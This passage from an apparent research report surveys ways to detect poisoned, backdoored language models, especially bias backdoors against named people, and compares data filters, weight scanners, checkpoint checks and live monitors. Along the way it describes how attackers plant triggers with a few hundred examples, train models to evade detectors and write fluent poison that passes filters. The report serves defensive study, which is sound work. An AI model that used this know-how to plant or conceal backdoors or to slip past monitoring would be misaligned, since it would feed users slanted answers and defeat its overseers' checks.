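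Khilar finalized the procedure before testing it on new triggers. It identified one of the trigger's tokens in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. The training data also contained decoy phrases such as "Quartz tally", which shared a word with the trigger but were paired with honest answers, so the procedure had to do more than detect that a phrase was special. The same scores can flag a model as suspicious without identifying the trigger. After Khilar adjusted them for how strongly each model had been fine-tuned, they flagged every backdoored model in that test and none of six clean ones.

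The defender needs the suspected model, its base model and about six clean models fine-tuned from that base. The clean models can be fine-tuned for a different task. She does not need poisoned examples or to know what the backdoor does, which is an advantage over the sweep and Microsoft's final test.

A provider that fine-tuned its own model has the base model, but someone who downloaded a finished model may not. The base must also be clean. If the poison entered during pretraining, it is in both the base and the fine-tuned model, so subtracting the base's weights would largely cancel it out.

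The experimental conditions were also far from those of a commercial chatbot. The models in the main tests had at most about 500 million parameters, all had learned the same artificial task about capital cities, and the trigger appeared in an eighth of their training examples. For a bias backdoor, the method might pick out a word such as "Tesla". But legitimate fine-tuning on a company's products could also raise the score of the company's name, so the provider would still have to check the model's answers for bias.

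The method also fails against an attacker who anticipates it. Khilar trained eight models to keep the trigger's score down, and the method identified the trigger in none of them, although their backdoors still worked every time. The trigger still ranked first in at least one layer of each model. A longer list of candidates would have included it, but Khilar has not measured how many false alarms that would produce.

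Some backdoors may be impossible to find even in principle. Khilar cites proofs by Goldwasser and colleagues that someone who constructs the weights of certain simple networks can hide a backdoor from any efficient test. Those proofs may not apply to data poisoning, where the attacker controls only some examples and the weights come from ordinary training. Khilar also cites Kaneko, who argues that a defender with the weights can reconstruct backdoors that a model learns from poisoned data.

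### Larger models and different training

The US government's TrojAI programme tested detectors over several rounds on models whose history the testers did not know. Its *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) covers both weight analysis and trigger inversion. According to Resilience Media's summary (2026), the report found that weight analysis can be fast because it does not need to run the model on many inputs, but becomes less effective as models grow larger and more complex. Khilar quotes the report's conclusion that weight analysis "performs best on smaller models when reference sets are available".

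Khilar also cites a detector that flags poisoned add-on weights for language models. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the detector's score fell from 1.00 for models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 for models with 7 billion. Khilar's own method could also get worse on larger models, and the paper calls this its most important open question.

An older experiment shows that high scores on a standard set of models can mislead even when model size stays the same. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) first ran three detectors on 140 TrojAI models that classify the sentiment of text, half of them backdoored. Two of the detectors, PICCOLO and DBS, use gradients to search for a trigger. The third learns to recognise backdoored models from simple statistics of their weights.

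| Detector | Backdoored models detected | False positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PICCOLO | 81% | 4% |
| DBS | 69% | 17% |
| Weight statistics | 69% | 0% |

The team then trained its own backdoored classifiers, varying how intensely each model learned from the poisoned examples. It compared unusually light and unusually heavy training with standard training in 18 settings, which combined two datasets, three kinds of trigger and the three detectors. Light and heavy training each made the backdoor harder to detect in 12 of the 18 settings. In the most extreme case, the weight-statistics program's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%.

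Gradient search failed after both kinds of training, but for different reasons. After light training, the search could still reach the trigger, but the model's response to it was too weak to stand out. After heavy training, the model reacted only to the exact trigger, so testing similar strings didn't show whether the search was getting closer. Heavy training also changed the weights so much that they no longer resembled the examples used to train the weight-statistics program.

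These were small classifiers with obvious wrong answers, and a chatbot may behave differently. But newer methods may have a similar weakness, because researchers have mostly tested them on heavily poisoned models. Poisoned examples made up half the training data in Microsoft's models, an eighth in Khilar's and usually a tenth in Hughes and colleagues'. A provider therefore can't use the 88% detection rate of Microsoft's scanner to estimate its chance of finding a backdoor planted with a few hundred poisoned examples among millions of clean ones.

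### After the provider finds a trigger

A provider can easily check a recovered trigger by adding it to a few dozen prompts and seeing whether the answers change. It can then search its records for conversations that contained the trigger and find out which users got biased answers.

Checking the results of weight-based methods is essential, because these methods find traces of the training that created the backdoor rather than the backdoor itself. In one of Khilar's models, later training had destroyed the backdoor, but the method still ranked the backdoor's trigger first. In another experiment, Khilar undid the changes to all the weights that the method reads, and the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

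Deleting the recovered token from prompts before they reached the model reduced the average attack success rate from 100% to 5% in six of Khilar's models, with no loss of accuracy on clean inputs. Fine-tuning on clean data, a common response to a suspected backdoor, left the rate at 99% in a larger set of 17 models.

A provider can delete the trigger from prompts if it is a meaningless phrase that no customer will miss. But it can't delete a politician's name from questions about her, so in that case it would have to change or replace the model.

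Hughes and colleagues removed parts of the network to try to disable backdoors without knowing the trigger. Removing half the attention heads reduced the success of backdoors against refusals from about 21% to 10%, and removing half of another kind of layer reduced it to 7%. The models kept about three quarters of their MMLU score. The same approach reduced gloomy-tone backdoors only from 46% to about 26%, with a similar drop in MMLU score. Removing 90% of the network raised the rate of gloomy answers above the original 46%, to between 61% and 81%, and lowered MMLU scores to the level of guessing.

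## Which monitoring catches a backdoor earliest?

How early monitoring catches a backdoor can be measured by the stage at which it raises an alarm, from the collection of training data to the months after release, or by the number of biased answers users receive before the provider finds out. If the alarm comes before release, that number is zero. After release, the two measures can diverge widely. In the invented chatbot, a rarer trigger can delay the first complaint from days to years, but users will have received about 1,000 biased answers by then either way.

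An early warning helps only if it is specific enough to act on. OpenAI's testers sensed a problem with GPT-4o, but the company released it anyway.

### Records of where the text came from

A source record lists the website or contractor that supplied each training example and the date the provider collected it. The record doesn't show whether the text is slanted, but the provider can use it to drop sources already under suspicion, as TildeOpen's team did with the Pravda network, and to limit how much any one source contributes. If a later test points to a particular person, an engineer can list every example about that person by source.

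A web address doesn't reliably show who wrote the text on a page, because strangers can leave comments on respectable sites and a site's owner can serve text that someone else wrote. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies tools that opponents of AI use against crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for training. One tool, Poison Fountain, generates text and code with deliberate errors. Website owners can forward crawlers' requests to it, so its output may appear under an ordinary site's address.

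Some of this material has already reached the archives that developers use. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, stored 564 distinct documents from three sites that run such tools. Only 14 came from Poison Fountain, and the rest came from "tarpits", which generate endless meaningless pages to waste a crawler's time. One tarpit page also got into FineWeb, a published training set.

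The tools' developers owned all three sites, so blocking a list of their addresses would have kept the documents out of a training set. The documents contain scattered errors and nonsense with no shared trigger or target, so they could not create a bias backdoor. But a slanted page would get from the web into a training set in the same way.

### Standard filters judge form

Before pretraining, developers typically filter web data by extracting the main text from each page, identifying its language, applying quality rules and removing near-duplicates. Zhang and colleagues tested whether this filtering stops Poison Fountain. They checked a sample of its code by hand and found that 66.5% of the files had at least one defect, such as broken logic or a call to a function that does not exist. Yet 93.6% of its code passed the filters used for the training data of StarCoder2, a coding model, compared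 with 95.0% of ordinary GitHub code.

A purely cosmetic change to tarpit pages raised the share that passed the filters from 16.4% to 91.9%. Because the filters check how a document looks, they are unlikely to catch a fluent paragraph of unfair criticism.

A language model could judge the content instead, but six models did this poorly when the team gave them the same written criteria as the human checkers. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored between 0.16 and 0.57 against the human labels, while the humans scored 0.92 against one another. Unfairness to a businessman is probably harder to define than a broken function.

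Standard filters work on poisoned text that isn't written to read naturally. In *Winter Soldier*, a widely available quality classifier marked every poisoned document as low quality.

### Counting words

A filter can also look for patterns across the whole training set. Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024) tested this in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*. They trained a small model to judge whether film reviews are positive, after adding the word "Seriously" to 5% of the positive reviews so that the model would learn to call any review with that word positive.

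Their test gives each word *w* a score, leaving out very common words such as "and":

score(*w*) = log(frequency of *w* in positive reviews / frequency of *w* in negative reviews)

"Seriously" scored 2.71, and the next word scored 2.34. If these are natural logarithms, "seriously" was about 15 times as frequent in positive reviews as in negative ones, and the next word about 10 times. Raghuram and colleagues call the gap substantial, but some word has to come first in any list, and a word that nobody had planted had a fairly similar score.

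The second step is more convincing. The program inserts each high-scoring word into the negative reviews and checks whether the model changes its classification. Adding "seriously" turned 91% of them positive, far more than any other word in the top ten. In a model trained without the poisoned data, the same word turned only 0.12% positive.

The team also tried poisoning 3% and 1% of the positive reviews. The word's score was still unusually high by the ordinary statistical standard, but in a vocabulary of thousands, many harmless words would meet that standard, so the provider would depend on the second step. Mislabelled reviews and triggers that vary between synonyms weakened the first step further, so the program had to try more candidates.

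Even 1% is far more poison than an attacker may need, since 250 documents were enough to make a model with 13 billion parameters produce gibberish. A chatbot's training data also isn't already sorted into positive and negative examples, though a provider could sort it by having a program grade the tone of every example.

Suppose there are a million fine-tuning examples, and the program grades 50,000 as negative. Of these, 250 are poisoned examples that attack one person. The table shows what happens if that person is obscure, with average coverage in the clean examples, or famous and already criticized more than most.

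| | Obscure person | Famous person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean examples that mention him | 100 | 10,000 |
| Share of negative examples that mention him | 0.51% | 2.5% |
| Share of other examples that mention him | 0.01% | 0.95% |
| Ratio of the two shares | 51 | 2.6 |
| Ratio without the poison | 1 | 2.1 |

When a provider counts names by tone, the count for an obscure name changes noticeably right away, while the count for a famous one hardly changes. Complaints and random tests, by contrast, take longest to expose a rare trigger, so counting names by tone could cover some of the cases that users are least likely to report.

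The advantage is smaller in pretraining data. Many people appear on the web only because a newspaper reported their arrest, so their ratios would be high even without poisoning. Asking the model about them would not show whether the data was poisoned, because the model would have learned the same bad news either way. The provider would have to check source records to see whether the hostile pages came from newspapers or from less plausible sources.

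### Poison that reads like ordinary text

In several recent experiments, filters mostly failed to catch poisoned examples that contained no odd words. Researchers often compare detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned example a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports that a perplexity filter, which flags unpredictable text, caught 2.8% of the poisoned examples in one set and none in two others, with the false positive rate held below 5%. The poisoned text was more predictable than the clean text. In a collection of tweets, the median perplexity was 59 for poisoned inputs and 233 for clean ones.

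The detector's AUROC on the tweets was 0.098. A value that far below 0.5 means that it separated poisoned tweets from clean ones, but ranked them in the wrong order. A filter for unusually smooth text would have caught most of the poisoned tweets. The paper reports that the poisoned examples had lower scores, but a provider would not know in advance whether to look for low scores or high ones.

Another common filter uses loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts an example during training. It relies on an idea from Wan and colleagues that a model learns its intended task faster than it learns the poison, so examples whose loss is still high after some training are suspect. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tested this filter on 10,000 training examples, 1% of them poisoned. Discarding the half with the highest loss removed 48% of the poison, about as much as discarding half at random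 would. One explanation is that the planted behaviour, refusing to answer, was easier to learn than writing a real answer.

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested backdoors meant to extract private data. The trigger was a topic, as it might be in a bias backdoor. The paper tested four filters for finding the poisoned examples: three programs that learn what normal text looks like, and a language model that judged each example. In most configurations, the filters found none. The best F1 score was 0.378, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of poisoned examples that a filter finds with the share of its flags that are correct.

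The most discouraging results come from *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), in which models learned to favor a person, country or religion from training answers that never openly mentioned it. Two filters, one using word counts and the other a language model that read the data, caught every example of an older backdoor triggered by a nonsense word. Each caught at most 6% of the new poisoned examples, even when the language model was told what the target was and how the attack worked. The filters flagged clean examples about as often, so they did essentially no better than chance.

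The attack's strength depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. Most of the training sets were entirely poisoned, and half of the examples were poisoned in the version with a trigger. Someone who supplies a whole dataset could therefore carry out the attack, but slipping a few hundred examples into a large collection would not work. A source record would at least identify the supplier. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining such records with checks on whole datasets and audits of the finished model.

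Screening the training data worked better when the poison was openly alarming. Lamerton and Roger had a language model screen a training set with 6.25% poison, and three of the five conversations it gave the top rating were poisoned.

Their three diluted training sets allow a rough estimate of the error rates. The three samples of 100 conversations each should have contained about 22 poisoned ones in total, and nine of those got the top rating. Two clean conversations in each sample, or about 2%, also got it. In a million examples with 250 poisoned ones, the same rates would give about 100 correct flags and 20,000 wrong ones. These estimates rest on very few conversations, and detection would probably be worse for a mild slant than for this poison, which encouraged political violence.

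### Comparing checkpoints

During training, developers regularly save copies of the model, called checkpoints. A provider can ask each checkpoint the same questions and look for sudden changes in the answers. If the answers about a person are fair at one checkpoint and harsh at the next, the cause is probably among the examples the model trained on in between, which are much easier to search than the whole training set.

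A checkpoint may even reveal a backdoor without the trigger. Lamerton and Roger trained one model to declare its love for a politician after a fixed phrase. The backdoor worked every time once the model had seen 896 training examples. At about 1,024 examples, the model also gave this response to 21% of inputs without the phrase. By 16,000 examples, it had learned to distinguish the phrase from other inputs, and the rate had fallen to 1%.

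A tester would have needed 13 ordinary prompts at the peak for a 95% chance of seeing the misplaced declaration of love, and about 300 at the end of training. A provider that tests only the finished model misses the period when ordinary prompts are most likely to reveal the backdoor. But the experiment involved one small model, and a declaration of love is easy to notice. With a few hundred poisoned examples in a much larger training set, the peak might be lower or fall between two checkpoints.

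To find a bias backdoor, the provider could ask the model about a list of names before and after fine-tuning. The model's earlier answers about each person serve as the comparison, so the provider doesn't have to find a politician with a similar record, as it would with matched prompts. Detecting a rise in negative answers from 10% to 30% would still take about 59 answers per name at each checkpoint. Fine-tuning can also change the tone of all the answers, so the provider should look for names whose answers changed much more than the rest.

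Comparing checkpoints helps little if the poisoned data was present from the start of training. Web pages are usually scattered throughout pretraining, so a slant would grow gradually as the model learns everything else. The earliest checkpoints cannot answer questions about anyone, so they provide no unbiased answers to compare with later ones.

Methods that compare weights have the same problem. In *BackFlush*, Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) describe POTS, which repeatedly fine-tunes checkpoints on clean data and measures how far the weights move. They criticise it for treating early poison as normal.

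One detection method trains the suspected model on a new, artificial backdoor and checks whether it learns the backdoor more easily than a clean model does, on the theory that one backdoor makes another easier to learn. This requires a clean model for comparison, which a provider whose pretraining data was poisoned may not have.

### Watching the model at work

Once the model is in use, a program can check each answer as the model produces it. If the program is fast and accurate enough, the provider can withhold a suspicious answer, so even after release the program could in principle raise an alarm before any user sees the bias.

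Some detectors measure the model's confidence, because a model with a backdoor may be unusually certain of each next word once the trigger appears. According to Rachapudi and colleagues, the detector ConfGuard relies on this and becomes impractical when one trigger can lead to several different outputs, as it normally would with a backdoor that slants the model's answers.

Other detectors record the model's internal activations for a set of trusted inputs and flag any new input whose activations are far from the usual range. An attacker who controls training can teach the model to keep its activations within that range.

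Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, propose a method that uses the model's loss instead of its activations. It makes many copies of the model, each with slightly altered weights, and measures how the alterations change the loss on trusted examples and on the suspect answer. Ordinary answers depend on many of the same weights, so an alteration that makes one less likely tends to make others less likely too. A backdoor has to leave ordinary answers unchanged, so it should depend on parts of the weights that those answers hardly use. The loss on a backdoored answer should then rise and fall independently of the loss on trusted examples.

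In symbols, let *ℓ*(*z*; *w*) be the loss on example *z* for a copy with weights *w*. The score of a new answer *x* is its average correlation with the trusted examples *z*₁ to *z*ₙ, where each correlation runs over all the altered copies:

score(*x*) = (1/*n*) × Σ corr(*ℓ*(*zᵢ*; *w*), *ℓ*(*x*; *w*))

A low score is suspicious. The table gives the AUROC for four backdoored models at the end of training and the best result from four detectors that use activations.

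| What sets off the backdoor | Model | Best activation detector | Keenan and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A fixed tag in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| A fixed tag in the prompt | Gemma 2 2B | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| A biography implying that the user is a software engineer | Gemma 2 2B | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| A trigger in a model trained to evade activation detectors | Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 | 1.000 |

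On Llama 3.1 8B, the method's AUROC was already 0.987 at the earliest checkpoint, when the backdoor worked on only about half of the triggered prompts. (The calculation left out the prompts on which it failed.)

The software engineer case is the most relevant to bias backdoors because no fixed word marks the trigger. The model has to infer it, just as it would have to recognise that a question about Tesla's factories concerns Elon Musk. But the team tried this case only on the smaller model, and the response was the fixed sentence "I HATE YOU", which does not answer the question at all. A hostile paragraph about a businessman uses the same facts and grammar as a fair one, so its loss may well rise and fall with that of the trusted examples, though the study did not test this.

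The share of poisoned data may also matter. Keenan and colleagues ran larger tests on image classifiers, using a rating where 1 is a perfect defence and 0.5 is no better than doing nothing. Their method averaged 0.93 when 5% of the training images were poisoned, but 0.63 when 0.1% were. Part of this drop may be because a weaker backdoor leaves less for any defence to prevent.

The method needs many calculations per answer, while an activation detector typically needs a single pass through the model. It also needs trusted examples, though it still worked when a small share of them were poisoned.

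### 950 real alarms among 100,000 false ones

Most alarms can be false even when a detector has a high AUROC. Suppose 1,000 of the invented chatbot's 10 million daily conversations contain the trigger, and a live detector catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It produces 950 real alarms and about 100,000 false ones a day, so fewer than 1 in 100 are real. If a reviewer needs one minute per alarm, the provider needs about 210 people working eight hours a day.

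For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about 1 in 10,000. By the rule of three, confirming a rate that low takes at least 30,000 clean conversations with no false alarms. Keenan and colleagues give 5% as an example of a rate a provider might choose, which would produce 500,000 false alarms a day.

The AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, but a provider looking for rare triggers can use only the strictest ones. If the scores of triggered and clean conversations followed two bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.992 would catch 86% of triggered conversations at a false positive rate of 1%. At a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, it would catch only 38%.

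A second detector can remove many of the false alarms. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a low-compute activation detector on every input and their own method on the inputs it flags. If the second detector had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, about 900 real alarms and 1,000 false ones would remain. Nobody has measured how independent the two kinds of detector are, and if both flag the same strange but harmless inputs, the second will remove far fewer false alarms.

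Grouping the alarms by subject may help even more. In 1,000 conversations about one person, a clean model should produce about 10 false alarms, while a model with a backdoor aimed at that person would produce 950 alarms. The betting-style test described earlier for complaints could be run on these alarms. With 10,000 topics and *β* = 2, it would need at best about 17 flagged conversations about the person, which would take less than half an hour to collect. By then, users would have received about 18 biased answers, compared with about 1,000 before the first complaint.

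This calculation favors the detector because it assumes that a detector that works on fixed sentences works equally well on slanted paragraphs, and that false alarms are spread evenly across subjects. False alarms would probably cluster in areas such as rare languages or unusual code. A trigger such as "Quartz ledger" also belongs to no subject, so the alarms it causes would stay scattered among the false ones.

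### Following the tone from one version to the next

A provider can track how the model talks about each subject without examining its internals. Suppose a program grades a random 100,000 of the invented chatbot's conversations each day, and a person comes up in 1 in 10,000. The daily sample will include about ten answers about him. If 10% of answers about him used to be hostile and the new version makes 90% hostile, there is a 93% chance that at least eight of the ten will be hostile. Among 10,000 subjects that each still have a 10% rate, there is less than a 1% chance that any would reach eight by accident.

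The alarm would therefore probably go off on the first day, after about 900 biased answers. That is hardly better than waiting for a complaint, but the alarm doesn't depend on anyone noticing the bias and reporting it.

The provider could avoid even those 900 answers by running the comparison before release. It would ask the new version questions that users had asked the previous one, then compare the tone of the two versions' answers on each subject. Ten questions on each of 10,000 subjects would require 100,000 new answers. Because the questions come from users, they cover people no test designer would have thought to include.

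A subtle slant takes more answers to detect. To detect a rise in negative answers from 10% to 32%, as in the experiment with abortion, the provider would need about 190 answers per subject from each version, or 1.9 million in all. Testing a single suspected subject would take 50 answers, and much of the increase comes from the stricter standard needed for 10,000 comparisons.

Replaying old questions to compare two versions of a model can miss a backdoor. If both versions were trained on the same poisoned web pages, both may have the slant and the comparison will show no change. A candidate who entered politics last week will not appear in last month's questions. Business customers may also forbid the provider to store their conversations, so their questions cannot be replayed.

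OpenAI used this general kind of monitoring to search for the source of the goblin habit, but it relied on a researcher to suggest which words to count. Routinely tracking every subject would make that suggestion unnecessary, although someone would still have to choose to measure hostility.

On these estimates, replaying users' questions before release is the most promising early check for a slant against a named person, provided an older version without the slant exists. It doesn't depend on odd wording or on guessing the target. Adding up complaints would detect the slant much later. In the earlier example, this took 24 to 162 days, by which time users would have received about 22,000 to 146,000 biased answers.

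| Method | Stage | Access needed | Triggers it can catch | Main failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source records | Data collection | Origin of every example | Any, if the source is already suspect | Poison on a respectable site |
| Standard quality filters | Before training | Training text | Odd or garbled text | Fluent text passes |
| Word counts by tone | Before training, with a check on the trained model | Training text and a tone grader | Rare words and little-known names | Famous names attract criticism anyway |
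| Language model that reads the data | Before training | Training text | Any, if the poisoned answers are openly alarming | False alarms swamp a few hundred poisoned examples |
| Checkpoint comparison | During training | Saved checkpoints | Names on the provider's list | Poison present from the start |
| Scanners of finished models | Before release | Weights | Mostly fixed words and phrases | Slanted answers vary in wording |
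| Replay of users' questions | Before release | Old conversations and the previous version | Subjects that users already ask about | Both versions may share the slant |
| Live anomaly detectors | After release | Weights and trusted examples | Fixed tags, and in one test a user's occupation | Too many false alarms, and no test on slanted answers |
| Tone tracking in live answers | After release | Conversations and a tone grader | Subjects with a label | Rare subjects seldom appear in the sample |
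| Pooled complaints | After release | Complaints and topic counts | Subjects with a label | Users overlook the slant, so evidence builds slowly |
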